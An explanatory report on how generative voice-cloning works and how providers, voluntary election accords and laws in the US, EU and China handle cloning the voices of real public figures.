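# Voice cloning policies for real public figures in generative audio models

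## How voice cloning works and where a provider can step in

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person, and a voice clone can speak sentences that the person never said. Speech synthesis is more than fifty years old, but for most of that time creating a new voice required many recordings of one speaker, and the result sounded mechanical. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces the change to neural networks, from Google's WaveNet, which generated natural-sounding speech in 2016, to VALL-E, which by 2023 needed only a few seconds of audio to imitate a speaker.

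The strongest argument for voice cloning is probably that it lets people who have lost the ability to speak talk in their own voice again, an example given in Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). The best-known misuse was in January 2024, when an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a phone call in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

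Companies that offer voice cloning models (providers) can block, check or mark what their customers make. Their hardest cases involve public figures, people whose voices many strangers would recognise, such as politicians, performers and broadcasters. Providers' options in these cases depend on how cloning works and when they act.

### From a recording to a clone

A cloning system takes a script and a reference recording, which is a sample of the person's real speech. A neural network called an encoder first converts the recording into numbers. Alibaba's Qwen Team describes two ways to do this in its *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). One produces a speaker embedding, a single list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds over the whole recording. The other produces a sequence of audio tokens. The encoder divides the recording into short steps, 12.5 per second in one Qwen version,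 and describes each step with 16 whole numbers from fixed codebooks. The first number mostly represents what the speaker is saying, and the other fifteen represent acoustic detail. The team says its model needs only three seconds of speech, which comes to about 600 numbers.

The generator then predicts audio tokens step by step, much as a chatbot predicts text. Each prediction depends on the script, the tokens so far and the numbers from the reference recording. Engineers call that last dependence conditioning. The same script with a different reference yields the same words in a different voice. A decoder turns the predicted tokens into a waveform, the signal that a loudspeaker plays. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), an October 2026 report on a commercial system, describes the same sequence with an added picture of the scene, so that the speech also fits the room.

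Conditioning on an embedding is fast. The alternative is to give the model the recording's tokens and a transcript so that it in effect continues the recording, which the Qwen Team finds keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. But in *Alania-2*, a report on a Turkish speech system, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) found that clones made by continuation skipped 21.9% of the words over 200 test streams. Conditioning on the audio alone reduced this to 1.7%, and on clean recordings the likeness stayed the same.

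None of this changes the model itself. Providers also offer a slower product, for which they fine-tune the model by adjusting its internal weights on more recordings of the speaker. In *Voice cloning*, ElevenLabs calls the quick version an instant clone and the fine-tuned version a professional clone, and recommends about 30 minutes of audio for the latter. Saygili and colleagues used only one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of training. Their clones' average likeness to the real speaker rose from 0.65 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

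Instant clones need so little audio that a minimum clip length does not protect anyone who has given an interview. OpenAI's developer guide calls for a clip of 10 to 60 seconds with at least five seconds of speech. ElevenLabs requires at least 10 seconds in total and recommends one to two minutes, while xAI's *Model Capabilities* page gives a maximum of 120 seconds. More audio helps up to a point. In the Turkish tests, likeness rose from 0.56 with a 5-second reference to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds, but with a full minute, much of the speech became unintelligible.

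### Four routes to a real person's voice

A user can imitate someone's voice by uploading a recording, converting live speech, asking a conversational model for an impression, or describing the voice in words. Most safeguards are designed for uploaded recordings, the most obvious of these methods.

Voice conversion takes a person's speech instead of a script, keeping the words but changing the voice. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) processes the target's reference recording once, before conversion starts, then converts the incoming speech in pieces of 120 milliseconds. The listener hears the result about 300 milliseconds late, because the system needs 240 milliseconds to gather enough sound and 58 to compute on one graphics card. *MeanVC* (2025) reports a total delay of about 212 milliseconds on a single processor core. These delays are short enough for a phone conversation, and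 there is no script for a provider to check.

A user can ask a conversational model to answer in the manner of a famous person without uploading a recording. Because the model has trained on many voices, it may shift its own voice towards that person's. OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* lists unauthorized voice generation among the risks of such a model. The bluntest remedy is to limit which voices the model can use. *F-Actor*, a research model from a 2026 paper of the same name, can speak only with a small fixed pool of speaker embeddings. Commercial assistants mostly speak in preset voices that the provider supplies, usually recorded with a hired actor. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since an actor's voice can still take on a president's accent and pauses.

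Voices generated from written descriptions are known in the industry as designed voices. With OpenAI's prompt-to-voice feature, a customer describes the accent, pitch, texture and pace in writing and gets a voice for GPT-Live, OpenAI's conversational voice model. All OpenAI API customers can use this feature without supplying a reference recording or a consent recording, whereas only customers OpenAI has found eligible may create a voice from a recording. OpenAI tells users not to request imitation of a named person or public figure. However, a careful description that names no one could still produce a soundalike of a famous speaker, meaning a voice that resembles theirs but was not copied from a recording of them.

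### Scoring whether two voices match

To decide whether an upload or a generated clip contains a given person's voice, software compares speaker embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting recordings against cloning, gives for two embeddings *a* and *b* as

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score, which runs from −1 to 1.

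The toy embeddings *a* = (3, 4, 0), *b* = (4, 3, 0) and *c* = (0, 3, 4) each have length 5, so the similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by 25. The sum is 24 for *a* and *b*, which gives a similarity of 0.96, and 12 for *a* and *c*, which gives 0.48. Real embeddings contain more numbers; Barrington and colleagues used 192 per voice.

The software treats two recordings as the same speaker when their score is above a similarity threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, *a* matches *b* but not *c*. At 0.45, *a* also matches *c*, which is a false match if they are different people. A missed match is the opposite error, in which the software treats two recordings of one speaker as different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold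 where the two rates are equal. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites equal error rates of 0.87% and 0.39% for two systems on a standard benchmark.

They also warn against applying such figures to other conditions. An embedding holds traces of the words, the microphone and the transmission channel as well as the speaker, so recordings of the same senator on a debate stage and on a bad phone line may score lower than the voice alone would suggest. Thresholds also don't transfer between encoders. Barrington and colleagues found an average score of 0.6 between each of their 220 speakers and the most similar other voice, while Saygili and colleagues, using a different encoder, set the line between same and different speakers at 0.45.

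That Turkish system compares a customer's live reading with the recordings the customer has uploaded. At a threshold of 0.45, it rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs. The test included only 13 speakers and 84 same-speaker pairs. Rejecting one of those pairs would give a rate of 1.2%, so the 0.5% was presumably estimated from the spread of scores rather than counted.

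Even error rates this low can swamp a provider with false matches. Suppose customers upload 100,000 recordings, 100 of which contain a certain senator's voice, and the Turkish error rates hold. The software would flag 99.5% of the senator's recordings (its recall), along with about 450 others. Only about 18% of the flagged recordings would be the senator's (its precision). The rest would be of people who sound like the senator, some of whom only wanted to clone their own voices.

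### Why public figures are a special case

Anyone can collect hours of clean speech from a senator or a singer, so even the 30 minutes needed for a professional clone are easy to get. Public recordings also help the provider, which can use them to compute an embedding of a head of state's voice without asking anyone. It could hardly do this for a private person whose voice it has never received.

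Limited evidence suggests that fakes of public figures are harder to catch because listeners already know their voices. With unfamiliar speakers, listeners in the Barrington experiments took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time, although they rarely confused two real people with similar voices. When asked whether a clip was real or AI-generated, they identified clones correctly 60.8% of the time. For familiar voices, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which participants who knew a professor correctly recognised the professor's clone in only 37% of cases. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) found 23% accuracy on high-quality fakes of familiar people, but it tested video, and its celebrity clips came from an outside source and may have been better fakes, so it is weak support for a claim about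 audio.

Doubt about real speech also does harm. Müller (2026) collected 35,532 judgments for *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* and found that people spot fakes about as well as they did in 2021 (71.2%, compared with 72.9% then), but their accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. A politician caught on a real recording therefore has a better chance than before of passing it off as fake.

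Comedians have long done impressions of presidents, and satirical commentators put invented words into a known voice to make a point about its owner. A similarity score measures only sound, so a comedy sketch and a fraudulent robocall can get the same score, and a provider that blocks on the score alone would then block both. To let the sketch through, the provider also has to consider the words, the labelling and the likely audience, which are all harder to check.

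### Six points at which a provider can act

A provider can step in when a customer opens an account or creates a voice, when a script or prompt arrives, after the model generates audio, when the audio is released, and when someone later tries to trace it.

Checks at account opening, such as proof of identity or a payment card, deter casual abusers and make a ban harder to evade, but they reveal little about intent. The magician who made the Biden audio was doing paid work for a political consultant, and an identity check alone would presumably not have stopped him from opening an account.

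Provider checks are most efficient when a voice is created, because refusing one clone prevents every clip that would have been made with it. The provider can require proof of the speaker's consent or compare the upload with a protected-voice list, which names people whose voices it blocks from cloning. Either check could have stopped the Biden clone, but they don't apply to impressions by a conversational model, which involve no upload. Providers may also check faster cloning products less strictly than slower ones. Saygili and colleagues require a live reading for professional clones but take the user's word for instant ones, and they acknowledge that they have no policy on public figures beyond requiring consent.

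A filter on the script or prompt can catch a request that names its target, or text that tells voters to stay at home. It doesn't work on live voice conversion, where there is no text to check. It also misses sentences that are harmful only because of who seems to be speaking, such as "I am withdrawing from the race" in a candidate's voice.

Generated audio is the only thing all four routes share, so it is the natural place to catch impressions and soundalikes. An output classifier is a separate model that checks this audio and can stop its delivery. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checking inputs and outputs during a conversation, with the option to steer the reply, interrupt it or end the call. It is difficult to check live audio quickly enough. *X-VC* releases sound 120 milliseconds at a time, but an embedding made from only a few seconds of speech depends heavily on which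 sounds happened to occur in it, as Yang and colleagues note. A provider of live audio must either hold the speech back until it has enough to judge, or let the first seconds of an imitation through.

The provider loses most of its control over the audio after delivery. It can still switch off a voice that runs inside a customer's application, and it can require the customer to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated, as OpenAI does. But it cannot stop a phone network or social media site from carrying a file the customer has already saved. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the Biden calls, received a $1 million fine.

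Tracing a clip relies on a mark that the provider has already added, either a watermark, which is an inaudible signal that software can recognise, or provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to the file about how and with what tool someone made it. Since 31 July 2026 OpenAI has put a watermark called SynthID into supported GPT-Live audio, and it offers a public tool that checks for it. A mark can help a journalist debunk a clip within hours, and it may lead to an account if the provider has kept records, but voters who received the clip as a phone call will already have heard it.

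All six points apply only when the audio comes from a provider's own servers. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes one, released in November 2026, that clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Its developers have no user accounts to close, and they could build in restrictions only before the release. A user whom ElevenLabs or OpenAI turns away can use such a model instead, and then only the networks and platforms that carry the clip can stop it.

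## What providers allow and forbid for real people's voices

A provider's usage policy is the contract under which it can remove a voice or close an account, and it determines what the technical checks have to stop. Policies on public figures vary widely. At least one company forbids imitating a politician even with the politician's consent, while ElevenLabs once let anyone imitate one as long as listeners could tell it was a joke.

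### How ElevenLabs' rules changed

ElevenLabs has tightened its rules on public figures several times, usually after a scandal or before an election. In early 2023, users of the message board 4chan posted clips that sounded like Emma Watson and Joe Rogan. According to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023), the company responded by announcing that free users could no longer create custom voices and that it would ban accounts reported for harmful content. These changes made abuse slightly more expensive but didn't prohibit cloning any particular person's voice.

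A year later there was still no general rule against cloning politicians. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in a Bloomberg article about the Biden call that the company's website allowed clones of public figures if the clips expressed "humor or mockery" and listeners could clearly recognise them as parody. The company's chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said the same month that it would remove audio that impersonated people without permission. The two positions are hard to reconcile because politicians rarely give permission for mockery.

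The parody rule also depended on how listeners would eventually hear the clip, which the provider couldn't see. A labeled sketch on a video site loses its label when someone forwards ten seconds of it as a voice message. ElevenLabs also couldn't check many clips by ear. It had 40 employees, five of them working on moderation, and customers had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If those five had each listened for 2,000 hours, they would have heard about 1% of it.

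According to Nover's *Hello?*, ElevenLabs introduced its list of protected voices, which it calls "no-go voices", in February 2024. The company said at the time that the first version covered candidates in presidential and prime-ministerial elections, starting with the US and the UK. Its terms at that point prohibited political campaigning that involved impersonation, chatbots or robocalls, but not other campaign uses.

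By the autumn the rules were much stricter. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) announced a ban on all political campaigning, including asking for votes or money, and a separate ban on mimicking candidates and elected officials. The company's list had grown to hundreds of politicians and celebrities. The announcement made no exception for parody or for politicians who had consented. On its face, it forbade a comedian's clone of President Biden, which had been permitted less than a year earlier.

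The list has kept growing, but public descriptions of it have sometimes been out of date. In April 2026, ElevenLabs' help page *What are No-Go Voices?* still described a safeguard for political figures, including those in "presidential elections in the US and UK". (The UK has no presidential elections.) By September, ElevenLabs had changed this to "prominent public figures". A customer who read the page in April could reasonably have concluded that a singer's voice was allowed, although the company had been blocking celebrities since at least 2024. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) gives the fullest description, naming public officials, political candidates, celebrities and "other widely recognized figures". It does not repeat the campaigning ban, but this is not evidence that the company has dropped it.

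ElevenLabs' current *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) dates from 9 October 2026. It applies to resellers, products built on the company's technology and copies that run on a customer's own device. Failed attempts to break the rules also count as violations. When ElevenLabs reviews a possible violation, it considers the purpose of the content and the circumstances, and customers can appeal.

A moderator can therefore allow a comedy sketch, but the no-go check may block the comedian first. It happens when someone uploads a recording, before there is a script whose purpose anyone could judge. ElevenLabs acknowledges in *Safety* that its safeguards may sometimes block "good actors".

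### Different providers, different rules

OpenAI's strictest rule bans users from asking for a named person, a public figure or a fictional character when designing a voice. The rule applies whether or not anyone would be deceived, so it covers even a satirist who plans to label the result.

OpenAI's general terms are looser. An October 2025 version of its *Usage policies* prohibits using a person's voice without consent only where the use could have certain effects, which seems to leave some room for obvious parody. A comedian might therefore be allowed to publish an impression but not to name the person being imitated when designing a voice.

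OpenAI's election rules mostly restrict scale and automation. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, in text, audio or images. The policy applies to every user, including those with no link to a campaign. A campaign may use OpenAI's models to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to make robocalls or run a public chatbot, or to tailor messages to groups of voters, even if an employee reviews each message first. OpenAI also prohibits fake endorsements and deceptive synthetic media. The Biden call would have broken at least two of OpenAI's rules, since it was a robocall and discouraged people from voting.

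These rules are less clear about a single recording for a large audience, such as one speech read by a candidate's authorised clone and played by a million people. OpenAI's examples mostly concern mass production and automated delivery, but its exception for speeches covers only those delivered by a person.

The music company LANDR is stricter about politicians than either. Its *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services*, last updated in January 2026, forbids customers from impersonating candidates or elected officials "regardless of whether authorization was obtained". It also forbids campaigning and excludes organisations whose business is political advocacy.

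LANDR forbids customers from putting an artist's real or stage name in a prompt, whether the artist is alive or dead, and also forbids song and album titles. A text filter can enforce this fairly easily, but a customer could get around it by describing an artist without naming them, for example by asking for a nasal folk singer from Minnesota with a harmonica. LANDR also forbids output that mimics a recording artist's voice or "identifiable characteristics" in a misleading way. This second rule can cover soundalikes, but someone has to listen to the song and decide whether it breaks the rule.

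xAI's documentation is at the other extreme. xAI's *Custom Voices*, updated in October 2026, gives advice on microphones, pop filters and room echo but does not mention the speaker's consent, public figures or elections. Any such limits would have to come from the company's general terms, which a customer following the guide may never open. Google also relies on general terms: Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to all the company's generative AI products that refer to it.

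The table compares the four companies' rules. The entries for xAI describe its voice guide only.

| | ElevenLabs | OpenAI | xAI | LANDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning another person | Not without consent | Only with that person's consent recording | No consent step mentioned | Not without consent or a legal right |
| Public figures and candidates | Blocks many well-known voices; 2024 rules ban mimicking candidates and elected officials | No requests to imitate a named person or public figure | No rule mentioned | No candidates or elected officials, even with permission |
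| Parody | Allowed in January 2024 if obvious; no exception in the later 2024 election rules | No exception in the voice guide | Not mentioned | No exception to the impersonation rules |
| Dead people | Not mentioned in its election statements | Cannot make the consent recording | Not mentioned | No names of dead artists in prompts |
| Political campaigning | Banned in the 2024 rules | No scaled or automated messaging | Not mentioned | Banned |
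| Who may use it | Cloning requires contact and payment details | Cloning for approved customers; described voices for all API customers | Cloning for US customers outside Illinois | No political advocacy groups; governments need approval |

### Politicians who want to be cloned

Some politicians have good reasons to use a clone of their own voice. Nover notes that former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan used AI to deliver a campaign address from prison. Jennifer Wexton, a congresswoman from Virginia, lost much of her ability to speak because of a degenerative brain disease. In 2024, she used an AI version of her earlier voice to address the House of Representatives.

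A rule based on consent would allow both Khan's and Wexton's voice clones if the provider could confirm it, while a ban on imitating politicians would stop both. ElevenLabs' autumn 2024 rules would have prohibited Khan's address on two grounds, as campaigning and as the voice of a politician. Wexton was not asking for votes, but she was an elected official.

ElevenLabs does not seem to have applied its ban so literally. In the same announcement, it took credit for helping lawmakers "reclaim their voices". It may not count an authorised clone as mimicry, or it may make exceptions case by case. Either approach would be sensible, but a politician who is losing her voice shouldn't have to guess whether she is allowed to clone it. LANDR's wording rules out both approaches.

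Consent rules can exclude some people by accident. OpenAI requires the speaker to read a fixed sentence aloud in a voice that matches the reference recording. Someone who has lost the ability to speak can't do that, and a prisoner may have no way to record the sentence.

A blanket ban on cloning public figures' voices puts the whole burden on people who cannot speak for themselves. There are few of them, and a company that can maintain a list of several hundred names can probably afford to have an employee review the occasional request from someone on it. The company could then tie the voice to one account and require a label on every clip. There is still a case for a ban. Voters can't tell by listening whether a clone is authorised, so every authorised one makes the next fake a little more plausible. A provider may also struggle to confirm that a party really speaks for a leader in prison.

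### Who gets access to cloning

A provider can avoid many of these decisions by limiting who may clone voices. The most restrictive option is to offer only preset voices. Customers then can't upload a recording to make an ordinary clone of a senator, so the provider needs no consent check. But Wexton couldn't have cloned her own voice with such a service, and a conversational model may still attempt an impression of a public figure.

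The middle option is cloning for approved customers. OpenAI directs applicants to its sales team and allows each approved organisation 20 voices made from recordings. A business with a contract has something to lose if it breaks the rules, and 20 voices are few enough for a person to review. But this process is better suited to a company that wants a brand voice than to a patient who will soon be unable to speak.

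The third option is to open cloning to everyone. xAI customers can create up to 30 voices for free in the web console and use them immediately in all its voice products. Creating voices through the API, which lets software do it automatically, requires an enterprise contract. This limits mass production, but someone who wants to fake one candidate needs only one voice. xAI offers cloning only in the United States and excludes Illinois, presumably because of the state's strict law on biometric data.

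Open access is riskiest when the remaining checks are weak. In a complaint about Speechify, a text-to-speech company, the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America alleges that the company relies on customers to certify that they have the right to use a voice. Speechify also has them read a script aloud, but the complaint alleges that a pre-recorded clip can defeat this check and that the company places no restrictions on cloning celebrities and political figures. If the allegations are correct, an open service can ask for consent and still leave politicians' voices unprotected.

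One company can use all three models at once, as OpenAI does for preset voices, clones and designed voices. The stricter process applies to cloning, which copies a voice most directly. Someone determined to imitate a real person's voice will probably try written descriptions first, because the only barrier at the point of access is an instruction not to name anyone.

### What an open-weight licence can enforce

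Developers of open-weight models can't vet each user, but they can attach a licence. Many use general software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which permit use for any purpose, so cloning a senator's voice does not breach them. Others use licences written for AI, such as the OpenRAIL family, which list forbidden uses and require anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same limits.

Such a list gives the developer grounds to sue, or to ask a hosting site to remove a copy of the model. This can work against a company that sells a cloning app under its own name, but it does little to stop anonymous users who run the model on their own computers, because the developer has no record of what they generate and cannot delete files they have already downloaded. Most violations would be discovered only if someone traced a harmful clip to both the model and the user.

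A developer who dislikes a model's licence may also be able to train a substitute. Saygili and colleagues used VoxCPM2, an existing speech model, to generate most of the training data for their Turkish system. They kept 16,423 hours of synthetic speech, which one graphics processor could produce in about 200 hours at the speed they report. Training the new model took roughly another 210 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, both steps would cost about $1,200, excluding discarded clips and failed experiments. Whether a licence on the first model would bind the second depends on how that licence defines a derivative, and courts have had little chance to test such definitions.

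The same team withheld its own model's weights, so customers who want to clone voices have to use the company's service, and the company can close their accounts. For a developer worried about fakes of politicians, this is a much stronger safeguard than any licence, but it also prevents outside researchers from running the model themselves.

### Voluntary promises about elections

Companies have also made public commitments. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, usually called the AI Elections Accord. According to Just Security's summary, it covers convincing AI-generated media that "deceptively fake or alter" the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures. On a plain reading, "deceptively" excludes obvious parody and voice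 clones that a politician has openly authorised. The Accord is therefore narrower than the ban that ElevenLabs, another signatory, adopted later that year.

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to hold the companies to the agreement. Senator Mark Warner's office (2024) announced in May that he had written to every signatory. By August, 20 companies had replied, including ElevenLabs, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota had not (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2024).

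The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, later graded signatories on whether they had kept each commitment. In one set of eight overall grades, it judged four commitments met, three partially met and one not met. Its sources included companies' own letters to Warner, so a good grade may show only that a company described a safeguard, not that the safeguard worked.

Senator Mark Warner wrote again in March 2026, this time to 17 companies, including ElevenLabs, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Warner's office (2026) described measures to anticipate, identify and counter manipulated media. The recipients ranged from AI developers to editing software firms and social networks. According to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*, this range was a sign that the problem had spread well beyond social media. Neither LANDR nor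 Speechify was among the recipients, and smaller voice companies can easily escape this kind of pressure.

By June, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had plans for the midterm elections. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) examined those plans in the context of Warner's letter. A week later, a group of civil-society organisations also appealed to technology executives in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026).

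These efforts did not satisfy the lawmakers. On 20 October, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that senior Democrats wanted social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information and deceptive AI content. The next day, 13 days before the vote, Warner said that technology companies had failed to keep their promises on deepfakes and that he had written to 25 of them (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). This was his own judgement, not the finding of an audit, and because the Accord is voluntary, he had little power to enforce it.

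## What the law requires of providers

Unlike the AI Elections Accord, statutes carry penalties, but in the United States most of these apply to the person who makes or spreads a clone, and seldom to the company that supplied the tool. No US federal statute requires a cloning service to check consent or to block a politician's voice. The European Union and China regulate toolmakers, but mainly by requiring them to mark synthetic speech, regardless of whose voice it imitates.

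| Rule | Who is liable | For what | Main exception | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on AI voices in robocalls | The caller | Calling without the recipient's consent | Emergencies and some exempt calls | In force since 8 February 2024 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Users, publishers, some toolmakers | Unauthorised use of a voice, or a tool made mainly for that | Parody and other speech the First Amendment protects | In force since 1 July 2024 |
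| US NO FAKES bill | Publishers, platforms, some toolmakers | Unauthorised digital replicas | News, satire, parody | Not law |
| California's AB 2839 | Whoever distributes the clip | Deceptive election media | Labelled parody | Struck down in August 2025; California has appealed |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers | Unmarked synthetic audio | Standard editing tools | Since 2 August 2026; older systems since 2 December |
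| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Professional users | Undisclosed deepfakes | Lighter disclosure for satire and art | Since 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Providers and platforms | Missing labels | Provider may omit the audible label if the user asks | In force since 1 September 2025 |

### Robocalls: the caller's responsibility

A few weeks after the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers who use them need prior consent from the person they call, in writing for telemarketing, unless the call is for an emergency or otherwise exempt. The FCC's (2024) headline declared AI voices in robocalls illegal, but the ruling does not ban them, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) pointed out.

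The rule requires consent from the listener, whether or not the person whose voice is cloned has agreed. A campaign therefore breaks it by playing its candidate's authorised clone to people who never agreed to such calls. A call that uses an unauthorised clone complies if the listener agreed to such calls, although it may well break other laws. The rule also applies when a live agent on the line controls the artificial voice, according to Inside Global Tech (2024). That presumably covers a caller who uses live voice conversion.

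In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in civil suits. Most judges would probably still agree with the FCC that the act's limits on "artificial" voices cover cloned ones, because a cloned voice is artificial in any ordinary sense of the word.

### When the toolmaker is liable

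Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) added voice to the personal attributes that state law protects. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that "voice" includes a simulation, so a clone qualifies even if it contains none of the original recording. A designed voice could also qualify if listeners readily identified it as a particular singer's. The act also applies to human impressionists, according to Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act*.

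The Tennessee General Assembly's *ELVIS Act* also makes anyone who distributes a tool liable if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's" voice and they know that the person did not authorise this. A model fine-tuned on one singer and sold under her name plainly fits. A service that will clone anyone's voice is a harder case. On a narrow reading, it is not liable because its primary purpose is not to produce any particular person's voice. But each stored clone has no function except to produce one person's voice, so a court could treat the clone as the tool. A provider that learned a customer had cloned a senator without permission, and kept the voice available, would then risk liability.

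Because liability depends on knowledge, a provider has some reason to avoid learning about violations. The federal NO FAKES bill (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) would partly fix this by treating deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge. It would also give private citizens as well as celebrities a national property right in their voice and appearance.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) holds a toolmaker liable if its product is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, if the product has only limited commercial use beyond that, or if the company knowingly markets it for that purpose. Otherwise, the company is not liable for replicas that customers publish. ElevenLabs and OpenAI would therefore have a strong defence for their general cloning services, but a company that advertised a ready-made "president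 voice" without permission would not.

Under the bill, a licence from a living person must be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than 10 years. The original bill let an authorised representative sign for a living adult, but the committee's version requires that person's own signature, so a political party could not sign for its imprisoned leader. The right would last for at least 10 and at most 70 years after the person's death, so the voices of recently dead presidents would still be protected.

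Platforms would have to remove an unauthorised replica after receiving a valid notice. The person who posted it could object, and Donaldson (2026) explains in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the platform would restore the clip if nobody sued within 14 days. That is slow for an election, because a candidate could have a legitimate parody taken down ten days before the vote and it might not return until afterwards.

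The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, although some members worried about its effect on legitimate speech. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would leave the ELVIS Act in place because it exempts state law that existed by 2 January 2025, but it would override later state laws on digital replicas.

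### Marking duties in Europe and China

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it. Professional users who publish a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial, but people who use the tool for purely personal purposes don't have to. For obvious satire, professional users must still disclose this, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The article doesn't prohibit cloning a politician's voice, even without the politician's consent.

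These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The extension came from the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that the law firm Cobalt reports entered into force on 27 July. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says that users who publish deepfakes did not get this extension. During those four months, a campaign could therefore be legally required to disclose that a clip was a deepfake even if its cloning service was not yet required to mark it. OpenAI began watermarking GPT-Live audio two days before the rules took effect, probably because of them.

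The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents practical steps for complying with Article 50. Independent experts drew up the code, and signing it is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). A provider can comply without following the code, but it would probably have to do more to show that it complies. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

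China puts more of the burden on the provider. Its labelling measures require a spoken notice or a recognisable sound in synthetic audio, plus a label in the file's metadata. A provider may leave out the audible label at a user's request, but must then make the user responsible for labelling and keep a log for at least six months. Earlier rules, in force since January 2023, also require voice-editing services to prompt users to get separate consent from the person whose voice is edited. Neither Article 50 nor the FCC ruling has an equivalent.

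### Parody and election deepfakes

More than two dozen US states restrict deepfakes in elections, and the leading court case over these laws began with a voice clone. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, written by his lawyers, Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and in September signed two laws against such material. AB 2839 allowed anyone who received deceptive election media to sue the person who distributed it, and AB 2655 required large platforms to take it down. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing.

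Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in August 2025. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections, and he cited the fake Biden calls as an example of the danger. But the law penalised only fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, so a fake that made a candidate look good was legal. The law also went further than defamation or fraud law, because a plaintiff did not have to show that anyone had relied on the clip or suffered an injury.

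The exception for parody did not save the law. The required label would have filled the whole screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A clip in which a candidate calls for open borders might lose her some votes and win her others, and the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

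The order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs but does not protect anyone else. California appealed in September 2025, and the plaintiffs filed their answer in March 2026. They also used it to defend a ruling that AB 2655 conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Kohls has been less successful in Minnesota, where a federal judge refused in January 2025 to suspend a similar law.

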